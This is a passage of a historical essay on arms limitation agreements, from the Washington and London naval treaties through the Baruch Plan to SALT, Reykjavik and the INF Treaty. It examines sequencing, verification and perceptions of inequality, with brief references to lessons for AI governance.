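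The Japanese navy drew a different lesson from its defeat in the Washington negotiations. In the mid-1920s, its committee on arms limitation blamed poor preparation. The committee wanted the other powers to recognise Japan's demands before the next conference, and it wanted to win over the Japanese public by then too. Codebreakers gain nothing by discovering a minimum that is already public, but a government that has announced one finds it very hard to accept less.

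### The navy splits

On the day Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio, a witness saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that war with America had begun. Over the next few years the navy split into two factions. The treaty faction, strongest in the Navy Ministry, shared Kato Tomosaburo's view that avoiding war with the United States was the essence of defence. The fleet faction, strongest in the Naval General Staff and at sea, gathered around Kato Kanji. Kato Tomosaburo, who had overruled the agreement's opponents without persuading them, became prime minister in June 1922 but died in August 1923. No one after him had the authority to hold the navy to the agreement.

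The treaty also damaged careers. The Japanese Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before, and Asada writes that three of the young officers involved in the political assassination of 15 May 1932 came from the classes affected by this cut. Officers at sea tried to make up for the missing ships with training. Four cruisers collided during a night exercise in August 1927, causing 120 casualties, and Kato Kanji told his commanders that they needed more such drills.

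The Washington Treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so the Japanese navy also built these. It planned to use large submarines, and later heavy cruisers, to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the ocean. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to limit these smaller warships but failed, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. Saito's delegation had worked out a compromise ratio with the British of 65 per cent for cruisers and destroyers, but the navy vice-minister in Tokyo, an ally of Kato Kanji, rejected it.

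Even so, opinion in the navy had not yet turned decisively against the Washington Treaty. In September 1928 a committee of senior officers reported confidentially that it was "on the whole advantageous" to Japan. They reasoned, as Kato Tomosaburo had, that because Japan was much the weaker industrial power, it gained by keeping the United States and Britain tied to fixed limits, even though its own limit was lower. The same report insisted on a 70 per cent ratio for smaller warships.

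### The London Treaty and the crisis of 1930

Japan went to the London conference of 1930 with three public demands: 70 per cent of the American total in smaller warships, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The compromise of 13 March gave it 69.75 per cent overall. Its limit in heavy cruisers was 60 per cent, but the Americans promised not to finish three of theirs before 1936, so Japan would have slightly more than 70 per cent until then. Japan and the United States were each allowed 52,700 tons of submarines.

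Wakatsuki Reijiro, the chief Japanese delegate, thought he had obtained almost everything, but his naval advisers thought he had obtained only the least important part. They wanted a certain number of submarines regardless of how many the Americans had, and Wakatsuki had accepted a third less tonnage than they wanted. The promise on cruisers was also temporary. When a Finance Ministry official brought up the cost of an arms race, Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, threatened to hit him. The civilian delegates sent their most sensitive cables home by a special route to keep them from the navy, but its codebreakers read them anyway. The British were also reading much of the conference's traffic.

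Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms, and Japan signed on 22 April. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, had opposed them to the end. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes the constitutional dispute that followed. The emperor held supreme command of the armed forces, and the navy claimed that the government had violated this authority by overriding Kato. The main opposition party and right-wing groups repeated the accusation. Yet the emperor had privately told Hamaguchi in March to make every effort to conclude the treaty. Hamaguchi won the dispute, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October. In November an attacker shot him, and he later died of the wound.

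The treaty faction lost power soon after its victory. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931. *Return to great power competition* finds that the navy, which had argued over the treaties through friendly journalists, lost control of the public debate in these years. Osumi Mineo, the vice-minister who had rejected the Geneva compromise, became navy minister in 1933 and forced out the leading supporters of limitation. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington Treaty required, and the limits ended on 31 December 1936.

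### Did the ratio harm Japan?

Kato Kanji feared that the United States would use its larger fleet to dominate China and force Japan out of the way. This did not happen while the treaty was in force. Japan took Manchuria, and neither Washington nor London stopped it. Goldstein and Maurer argue in their introduction that the naval limits hurt the two stronger powers, because those powers did not rearm quickly enough in the 1930s. The American victory in the Pacific is no evidence against the 60 per cent ratio, since the limits had lapsed five years before the war there began.

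Whether the treaty saved Japan from a race it would have lost depends on what Congress would have done without the treaty. Buckley reports serious doubts within the Harding administration that Congress would pay to finish the ships. If those doubts were right, Hughes gave up ships the United States might never have finished, and Japan accepted permanent inferiority in return. John Maurer, in the same volume, disputes political scientist Bruce Berkowitz's broader claim that domestic politics would have stopped the building anyway. He points out that earlier attempts at a naval agreement had failed and that Britain had reluctantly decided in the winter of 1920–21 to compete.

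Smaller warships partly test whether the ratio held Japan back, because nothing capped their numbers between 1922 and 1930. By Kato Kanji's own figures, Japan had reached 74 per cent of American strength in these classes, and above 80 per cent in heavy cruisers. Japan did better without a ratio than with one, which is the best evidence for the grievance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Congress had less reason to hurry while the treaty capped Japan's battleships, and it could have started spending at any time. Battleships were also far more expensive, and Japan was already struggling with a postwar recession when Hughes made his offer. Japan was probably better off with 60 per cent than with no agreement, so the treaty was unequal but not a tool of the stronger powers in the more serious sense.

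The ratio did feed the revolt, though its size may have mattered less than the inequality itself. Asada calls Kato Tomosaburo's success in Washington a Pyrrhic victory and sees Japan's response to the treaties as part of its path to war. But the London Treaty of 1930 gave Japan almost exactly 70 per cent overall, and the crisis was worse than in 1922. By then, Kato Kanji had decided that even 70 per cent was too little. The navy also had other grievances. The national defence policy of 1923, which Kato Kanji influenced, described a clash with the United States as inevitable and blamed American economic ambitions in China and discrimination against Japanese immigrants.

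The fleet faction prevailed in 1934. Japan could now build as many battleships as it could afford, but, as the committee of 1928 had understood, so could the United States, which was also free to fortify Guam and the Philippines.

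## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the Soviet refusal

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of those it had once the authority's controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that every country destroy its bombs first and leave most of the controls for later. The two governments never agreed on the order, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

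Unlike the Washington Treaty, which held Japan to a lower limit for as long as it lasted, Baruch's plan would have ended in parity, because no country would own a bomb. The Soviet Union objected to the years before that, when the United States would still have its bombs but the Soviet Union would already have opened its territory to the authority.

### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to Baruch

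In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee on nuclear controls under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee left the drafting to five consultants, including David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity agency, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They published their plan as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas et al., 1946).

According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written to draw lessons for AI and other new technologies, the consultants did not think inspection would be enough. Inspectors would have to work out the purpose of each uranium plant a government ran. If only an international body were allowed to run such plants, finding one in national hands would itself be a sign of cheating.

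That body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and the plants that made bomb material. It would also research explosives itself, so that it could recognise a secret weapons project. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants hoped would be hard to turn into bombs, though other scientists soon called this impractical. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

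The consultants acknowledged that the plan would end the American monopoly sooner, but they expected other countries to catch up within five to twenty years anyway. If the plan broke down halfway, they wrote, the United States would still be "in a favorable position", because the bombs and the plants would be on its soil. They meant this to reassure Americans, but the same advantage was a reason the Soviet Union might refuse.

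Acheson (1946) added, in the letter accompanying the report, that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the authority began work. The United States would have to stop "at some stage", which Washington would choose later. A United Nations record shows that the Soviet delegate was still quoting this letter against the Americans more than three years later.

Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country would be able to veto. Under the UN Charter, the Soviet Union and the other four permanent members of the Security Council could each block such penalties. Baruch also made American disarmament conditional on both the controls and the punishments being in place. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he left more of the mining and refining to private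 companies.

The order of steps that worried Moscow predates Baruch's plan. Zaidi and Dafoe describe an early survey of Soviet uranium as a feature of his plan, but the consultants had already called control of raw materials "the first job" of the authority. A Soviet official who objected to revealing the country's mines while the Americans kept their bombs would have had much the same objection to the consultants' gentler plan.

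### Who would have run the risk at each step

Gromyko's short draft convention would have banned the production, storage and use of atomic weapons. It would have taken effect once the Security Council approved it and all five permanent members, along with at least half the signatories, ratified it. He also proposed committees under the Security Council to organise the exchange of scientific information and to see that countries kept the agreement, but the draft convention did not provide for inspections.

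| Plan | Step | Who would have run the main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch | During the talks, the United States explains enough nuclear science for others to judge the plan | United States, slightly |
| Baruch | Governments ratify a charter and create the authority, which receives most of the remaining science | Both: the United States loses secrets, and the Soviet Union loses its veto over punishment |
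| Baruch | The authority surveys uranium and thorium and takes control of them | Soviet Union, which reveals its resources while the United States keeps its bombs |
| Baruch | The authority takes over existing plants and builds others abroad | Soviet Union, but less as plants and know-how spread |
| Baruch | With controls and punishments in place, the United States gives up its bombs | United States, if the authority misses a secret bomb |
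| Gromyko | Within three months of the ban taking effect, every country destroys its bombs | United States, the only country with any |
| Gromyko | Within six months, each government passes its own laws against violations | United States, which relies on Moscow to punish Soviet violators |
| Gromyko | Committees under the Security Council work out controls | United States, because the Soviet Union can veto enforcement |

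The risk in the first row was small. Acheson's committee estimated that the early disclosures might save up to a year for a well-equipped country that would otherwise need five to build a bomb. The third row mattered far more. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained in September 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. He wrote that Washington was asking to see both, after which "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game". Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could leave after the survey having given up little.

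The survey would have been valuable to Washington. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and lacked the technology to exploit it quickly. American officials therefore expected to keep their monopoly for many years. A reliable survey could have corrected that expectation, and the Soviet Union could not have taken the information back if the United States then left the agreement.

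Baruch gave no date for the last step of his plan. He said the charter should fix the stages or set out how to move between them, so a date could still be negotiated. Without a date, the Soviet Union would have had to trust that the Americans would one day find the controls good enough.

Gromyko's sequence would have shifted the risk to the Americans, though they had fewer bombs to destroy than almost anyone knew. They had about seven in early 1946. A military staff plan from that January assumed 196, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. The Soviet draft also did not mention the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the explosive material. If the factories had stayed open for civilian use, the United States might have been able to rebuild its stockpile before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

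Secrecy about the number of bombs would have caused trouble under either plan. Suppose the United States had destroyed seven bombs and announced that it had none left. Its own war planners, who assumed it had 196, would have doubted the claim, and Moscow had even less reason to believe it. Gromyko's draft lacked the inspections that the Soviet Union itself would have needed to be sure the Americans had disarmed.

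One way to address the problem of who acts first, which proposals for international limits on AI training also face, is to exchange small concessions. The United States might have dismantled a bomb for each Soviet region that the authority surveyed. But it had only seven bombs, so the exchange would not have covered many regions, and Washington would have had to reveal how few it had before the bargaining began.

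### The veto and the December vote

Baruch defended the ban on vetoes by saying there would be little time. He said a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or perhaps sooner if it had prepared in secret. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates applauded the speech but privately called the ban "unrealistic".

Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the veto was irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, and even go to war, whatever the Security Council decided. This seems right about war. By the same argument, the Soviet Union would have lost little by giving up its veto, but it had reason to care about lesser penalties and about who would decide that it was guilty. It could expect to lose most votes in a body where Poland was its only reliable ally. Baruch had told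 the American public that the clause removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to drop.

The Soviet position on inspection changed that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. On 29 October Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the UN as an attempt to preserve the American nuclear monopoly, a charge that China later made against other nuclear treaties. Nine days later he asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed.

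In June 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed inspectors who would visit mines and plants periodically and make special visits if they suspected a violation. But governments would keep their plants, and any punishment would still go through the Security Council. The proposal narrowed the dispute over access but did not change the dispute over ownership and the veto.

According to Time's *The Inflexibles*, Baruch treated the slightest change to his plan as an outrage until December, when most of the Commission opposed his demand for an immediate decision. He then made his first concession, accepting a Canadian compromise under which the Commission would approve the plan in principle and a working committee would later revise its wording. On 20 December ten members voted for the compromise and Poland abstained, while Gromyko refused to take part in the discussion, according to The Harvard Crimson's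 *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946).

The Commission adopted its full report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko objected that the report did not clearly place the control system under the Security Council, that its proposals to limit the veto amounted to a revision of the Charter, and that the first step should have been a ban on atomic weapons. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

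### Sincere offer or propaganda

Historians disagree about whether Washington wanted the plan to succeed. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a later study for Congress, calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants believed in their version. Truman's position is less clear. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he would not give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. He might well have set that condition whether he wanted an agreement or expected the condition to prevent one.

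The historian Shane Maddock takes the opposite view, that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Zaidi and Dafoe do not go that far about its design, but they conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating only for propaganda. They also offer more ordinary explanations for Baruch's changes, including vanity, sympathy for private business and caution about Soviet cheating. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress trusted him, and soon regretted it. Baruch then chose advisers who knew little about atomic matters. This looks more like muddle than a trap, although Baruch's refusal to bargain once Moscow had objected had much the same effect.

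On the third view, the terms hardly mattered because Stalin would have rejected any plan. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country and does not seem to have feared an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. So even on Gromyko's account, Stalin refused partly because he distrusted the American offer, and the cables cannot show how he would have answered a better one.

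The third view still has the best evidence. It does not refute the Soviet complaint about the order of steps, because even a Soviet leader who did not want a bomb would have faced the same years of exposure.

### Did events justify the fears?

The Soviet Union feared that international control would preserve the American monopoly. Because the plan never took effect, nobody can know whether the United States would have given up its bombs. It kept making them throughout the talks. The Y-12 National Security Complex, the Oak Ridge site that helped produce uranium for the bombs, describes its plants as "running full tilt" in those months.

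The Soviet Union lost little by refusing. It had a bomb a little over three years after Baruch's speech, and it had kept both its veto and its secrecy. If it had accepted, it might have spent those years without a bomb while the authority was being set up and the Americans kept theirs. Yet the completed plan would have suited Moscow well, because it would have taken the bomb away from the Americans, whose officials saw it as a counterweight to a Soviet army that their own reduced forces could not stop in Europe. The plan favoured the United States during the transition and might have favoured the Soviet Union afterwards, which helps to explain why each government wanted the other to move first.

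Washington feared that the Soviet Union would sign a ban and build a bomb in secret. The evidence supports this fear. When Gromyko proposed to outlaw atomic weapons, his government was already building one as fast as it could, and nothing in his draft would have uncovered the work. The first Soviet test, in 1949, surprised most American intelligence analysts even though they had been watching for it.

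The number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The United States and the Soviet Union might both have been safer under a plan that left one of them exposed for a few years. But most American policymakers looked no more than a decade ahead and were confident of winning any race, while Stalin thought he could catch up.

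## American and Soviet missile treaties from SALT to the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to abolish a class of them. By then the Soviet Union, which first tested an atomic bomb in 1949, had long since caught up. But the two arsenals differed, so any definition of equality favoured one side. The Soviet Union relied mainly on large land-based missiles, while the United States spread its weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and had two allies with nuclear weapons of their own.

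### Counting launchers in 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One was a treaty on missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, at the levels that the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives:

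| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |

The agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 38 per cent more missile launchers than the United States. Either side could add submarine launch tubes only by scrapping the same number of older launchers, so the extra tubes did little to change the totals. The Soviet Union was the stronger party in the launchers that the agreement limited, and the Americans were the side that feared an unequal deal.

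Washington accepted the gap because the agreement left out several Western advantages. The United States had at least twice as many long-range warheads as the Soviet Union and had begun to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile, which the Soviet Union could not yet do. The United States also had about three times as many long-range bombers, which the agreement did not count. *The Aftermath of SALT*, a magazine primer on the accords, also mentions American carrier aircraft that could reach Soviet territory with nuclear weapons. The agreement did not limit British and French missile submarines either. Soviet negotiators could argue that their extra launchers only made up for these advantages.

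Under a limit on launchers, a country can still add warheads by putting more of them on each missile. By 1975 the United States had put three-warhead missiles in 550 of its silos. If each silo had previously held a single-warhead missile, this added 1,100 warheads and no launchers.

The SALT I negotiators limited launchers partly because satellites could count them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that satellites verified compliance without inspectors on the ground, and that each side promised not to interfere with them. A satellite can photograph a silo but cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Mobile missiles were even harder to monitor, so the United States wanted to ban them. It failed, and could only state formally that it would consider their deployment inconsistent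 with the agreement's aims, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Relying on satellites let both governments avoid the exposure that comes with inspection, but it meant limiting launchers, which were a poor measure of their strength.

American critics feared that the Soviet Union would learn to put multiple warheads on its missiles and would then have both more launchers and bigger ones. They were right that the American lead in multiple warheads was temporary. The Soviet Union caught up within a few years, and about 300 of its heaviest missiles could eventually carry up to ten warheads each. But the United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967 while the Soviet Union was still building them, so the freeze on launchers stopped only Soviet growth. Without it, the Soviet lead in launchers would probably have been larger.

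### Jackson's equality and the Vladivostok ceilings

In September 1972, Congress approved the Interim Agreement in a resolution that included an amendment by Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator. In the amendment, Congress asked the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in any later treaty. In statements from that summer, collected by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), Jackson called for equal numbers of launchers, adjusted for throw-weight, the load that a missile can carry. He wanted the balance to cover land-based missiles, submarine missiles and intercontinental bombers.

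His list included launchers and throw-weight, the two measures on which the United States trailed. It left out warheads, of which the United States had more, as well as American aircraft near Soviet borders and the weapons of American allies. Nixon's administration still supported the amendment.

President Gerald Ford met Brezhnev at Vladivostok in November 1974 and secured equal limits. Each side could have up to 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads, according to Ford's account in the Ford Library. The Soviet Union had wanted to count American aircraft based within reach of its territory, as *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records, but it dropped that demand.

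The equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers would have required the Soviet Union to scrap 104 and allowed the United States to add 117. According to data the two governments exchanged in 1979, the Soviet Union had 2,504 and the United States had 2,283.

American negotiators wanted a separate limit on heavy Soviet missiles with multiple warheads. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Vladivostok, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that whether the Soviet Union had 200 of them or 300 "would make no difference" strategically, but a limit would help politically in the United States. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told Brezhnev that such a limit was out of the question.

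Kissinger had reason to worry about opinion at home, because critics called SALT II, the treaty that grew out of Vladivostok, unequal even though it set equal ceilings. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), one speaker praises it for ending an imbalance in the Soviet Union's favour, while another says it fails the standard of Jackson's amendment. Equal totals had settled the complaint of 1972, but critics could always point to another measure on which the Soviet Union was ahead. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and it never took effect.

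### Limiting defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the other agreement of May 1972, let each side defend two sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

Limiting missile shields makes sense because a weak shield is most useful to an attacker. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one side also has 100 interceptors that never miss. The interceptors are nearly useless against an attack by all 1,000 missiles. But if their owner strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles, they can stop the 100 that remain. The rival therefore has good reason to build more missiles.

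The Soviet Union had the only working missile defence, around Moscow, but the United States was widely thought to lead in the radars and computers that a better one would need. The United States gave up the chance to exploit that lead, and in return the Soviet Union stopped adding missile silos. American negotiators had insisted on linking limits on defences to limits on offensive missiles. *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, from Kissinger's office, lists the expected complaints that Americans would be left with a worthless defence of their missile silos and a useless one of Washington, while the Soviet defence of Moscow would at least work against China, Britain and France. The notes do not include the more durable objection that a country with better technology might later want to use it.

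### The offer to share at Reykjavik

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles that might be based partly in space. He offered to share it with the Soviet Union when he met its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in 1985. Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

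Reagan and Gorbachev met again at Reykjavik, in Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev proposed that each side cut every type of long-range weapon by half. Reagan objected that the Soviet Union had more to begin with and would still have more afterwards. Gorbachev handed over a sheet of figures that listed more than 500 American bombers, and Reagan replied that only a little over 200 of them worked. His Secretary of State, George Shultz, suggested that the old ones might be cut, in which case the United States could have halved its listed total without losing any working bombers.

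That afternoon Reagan restated his offer more formally. The United States would immediately sign a treaty committing it to share the benefits of missile defence in conjunction with the elimination of ballistic missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day records Gorbachev's answer at the end of the session. He said he was sorry, but he could not take the president seriously. The United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, he said, and giving away high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits, but Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

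Gorbachev judged Reagan's promise to share the missile shield by the export controls of the day, which seems sensible. Reagan was probably sincere, but he had little more than two years left in office, and the shield might take ten years to build if it worked at all. Another president and another Congress would have had to hand it over, and Reagan could not bind them. They would also have had a serious security reason to refuse, since a defence is easier to defeat for anyone who knows in detail how it works.

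Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, a guide to both governments' records, wonder what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer to share missile defence technology. Washington would then have been under pressure to deliver. But Gorbachev would have found it much harder to keep opposing tests of the system, so he would have made an immediate concession in return for technology due in the 1990s. Reagan could have made the promise more believable by lifting one of the export controls Gorbachev complained about, such as the one on milk factory equipment, at very little loss to the United States.

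The talks broke down the next day over the word "laboratories". Both sides were ready to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to halve their long-range weapons in the first five. Gorbachev wanted to confine tests of space-based defences to laboratories during those ten years, and Reagan refused. The record of the last session, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War*, also shows a less famous dispute over which weapons to abolish. The American text would have abolished all ballistic missiles by 1996, while the Soviet text would have abolished all strategic weapons, and Gorbachev asked about aircraft. This mattered because the United States led in bombers and would have been ahead in a world without ballistic missiles. Reagan replied that he would be happy to get rid of every nuclear weapon, and Gorbachev agreed, but they still could not agree on whether to confine the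 tests to laboratories.

Gorbachev told Reagan that if an agreement had a winner and a loser, the loser would take steps to undermine it after ratification. The Japanese navy had done much the same after the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. It is less clear what he feared from SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme. He had said the day before that it was of no military concern to the Soviet Union, and Savranskaya and Blanton report that his scientists had told him decoys could defeat it cheaply. He also said that people in Moscow would call him a dummy if he allowed tests outside the laboratory. On 30 October, too late for the larger deal, the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, discussed allowing tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space.

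The United States never built the shield Reagan described, so his promise to share it was never put to the test.

### Unequal cuts to zero

The two leaders came closer to agreement on medium-range missiles. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to station American missiles in Europe, while offering to negotiate. In 1981, two years before the first arrived, Reagan proposed that neither side should have any medium-range missiles. He was asking Moscow to scrap missiles it had already deployed in exchange for the United States cancelling a deployment it had not yet begun.

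The Soviet Union's main complaint was that Britain and France would keep their missiles. At Reykjavik Gorbachev asked how Reagan could speak of a zero solution in Europe when only the Soviet Union would have no missiles left there. Reagan said that the British and French weapons were for defending those countries and would not be used if, for example, West Germany came under attack. Gorbachev replied that the British forces were integrated with the American ones, including their targets. His argument was the stronger one, because Britain assigned its missile submarines to NATO. He gave way anyway, as he had told the Politburo he might.

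Gorbachev also accepted an American formula for the SS-20 missiles in Asia, which Reagan feared the Soviet Union could move back towards Europe. The Soviet Union would keep 100 warheads in Asia, and the United States could keep 100 on its own territory, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the Sunday morning. Gorbachev then asked when the United States would start making concessions. He said Washington seemed to think Moscow wanted disarmament more, and might hope to use that to make Moscow capitulate.

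After the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev insisted that nothing could be settled separately from the US Strategic Defense Initiative. In February 1987 he dropped that condition too, and on 8 December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, in Asia as well as Europe.

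By the INF Treaty's 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The difference in warheads was larger because the Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, which could carry three warheads each. Fully loaded, the Soviet missiles would have carried 3,154 warheads and the American missiles 846.

Those figures overstate the Soviet sacrifice. The SS-20s threatened America's allies, whereas the American missiles in Europe threatened the Soviet Union itself, and the fastest of them, the Pershing II, could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes. Although Moscow gave up more missiles, only it removed a threat to its own territory. West Germany also promised to scrap 72 older missiles for which the United States held the warheads, which met a small part of the complaint about allies.

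Soviet officers were angrier about the SS-23. They maintained that its range was only 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover, and that Gorbachev gave it up because the Americans insisted. Britain and France kept their missiles, as Moscow had feared, but the Soviet Union still had thousands of long-range warheads that could reach both countries. It is hard to find any later event in which exempting the British and French missiles harmed the Soviet Union.

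### What the inspectors were allowed to see

The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors since the Baruch Plan. In the SALT talks, it had even left the Americans to supply the figures for Soviet forces. At Reykjavik, Reagan asked for an exchange of data, observers at the destruction of missiles, and on-site inspection of the remaining missiles. Gorbachev said his side would want verification "three times more than the U.S. side".

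The following year, the United States retreated from its own proposal for inspectors to visit suspicious sites almost anywhere at short notice. As the Soviet Union became more willing to agree, American military officers, intelligence agencies and weapons companies considered what Soviet inspectors might see in their own buildings, and the United States accepted more limited inspections. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe affected the more open country as well.

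Under the INF Treaty, each side listed its missiles and the places that held them, and inspectors could visit only the listed places. Each side could make up to 20 surprise visits a year at first, and up to 10 later. A team named the site after landing in the country, and its hosts then had nine hours to take it there. Before destroying a missile, the owner could remove the warhead's nuclear device and the guidance system. Inspectors therefore did not need to see how a warhead worked, but the treaty also did not require either side to destroy its nuclear explosives.

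Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The American inspectors went to the Votkinsk factory, which had assembled the SS-20 and was now assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed but that contained a part much like part of an SS-20. They stayed at the gate, where they could measure large containers, X-ray them and open a few each year. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent several missiles out without X-rays while the two governments argued over how the machine should work. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah that had made motors for the Pershing II. The Americans probably learned more, because they could count complete new missiles as they left for the Soviet army.

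Inspections based on a country's own list can miss missiles that are not on it. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have SS-23 missiles of their own. Moscow said it had left these off its list because it had transferred them before signing the INF Treaty. There were few of them, and the three countries' new governments had little use for them. But inspectors had not found them, despite having full access to every declared site.

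### Weakness or new thinking

Moscow may have accepted such lopsided cuts because it could not afford to refuse. Its economy was in trouble, and the price of oil, its main export, had collapsed in 1986. When Reagan complained at Reykjavik that the Soviet Union was not buying enough American wheat, Gorbachev answered that the money for it was now in America and Saudi Arabia. Two days later he told the Politburo that an agreement would have created better conditions for economic development, and that "this is the main thing", according to the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*.

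The other explanation is that Gorbachev had a different idea of security. He told colleagues in September 1986 that talks would achieve nothing unless the Soviet position took account of American security interests. That January he had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The National Security Archive (2016) found in declassified papers that many American officials dismissed this proposal as propaganda, although Reagan welcomed it.

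The Politburo notes don't settle why the Soviets made concessions. Gorbachev said the Americans were wrong to think that internal difficulties would force Moscow to accept their proposals, and his colleague Yegor Ligachev denied that American pressure had produced the Soviet concessions. Both would have said this to the Politburo whether or not it was true. Gorbachev also told the meeting not to touch defence spending, which fits badly with the idea that he was disarming to save money. The notes are also full of plans to use Reykjavik as propaganda against Washington, which suggests that he had not stopped thinking of it as an adversary.

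Economic trouble seems to explain why Gorbachev wanted calmer relations, but not why he accepted these terms. Scrapping missiles that the Soviet Union had already paid for saved little. A leader with the older view of security might have sought a cheaper arms race and kept the SS-20s. Gorbachev seems to have decided that the SS-20s had made the Soviet Union less safe by prompting the United States to deploy missiles in Europe. That supports both explanations, since the American deployment gave Washington leverage and Gorbachev's change of view made him willing to give up the SS-20s to end it.

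Ligachev told the same meeting that he had first thought of separating medium-range missiles from the rest of the package. He rejected the idea because "Europe would slip away", meaning that Moscow would lose its influence on European opinion. Four months later Gorbachev did separate them. Circumstances had changed little by then, so his decision looks more like a political choice than one that economic weakness forced on him.

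### How the two treaties ended

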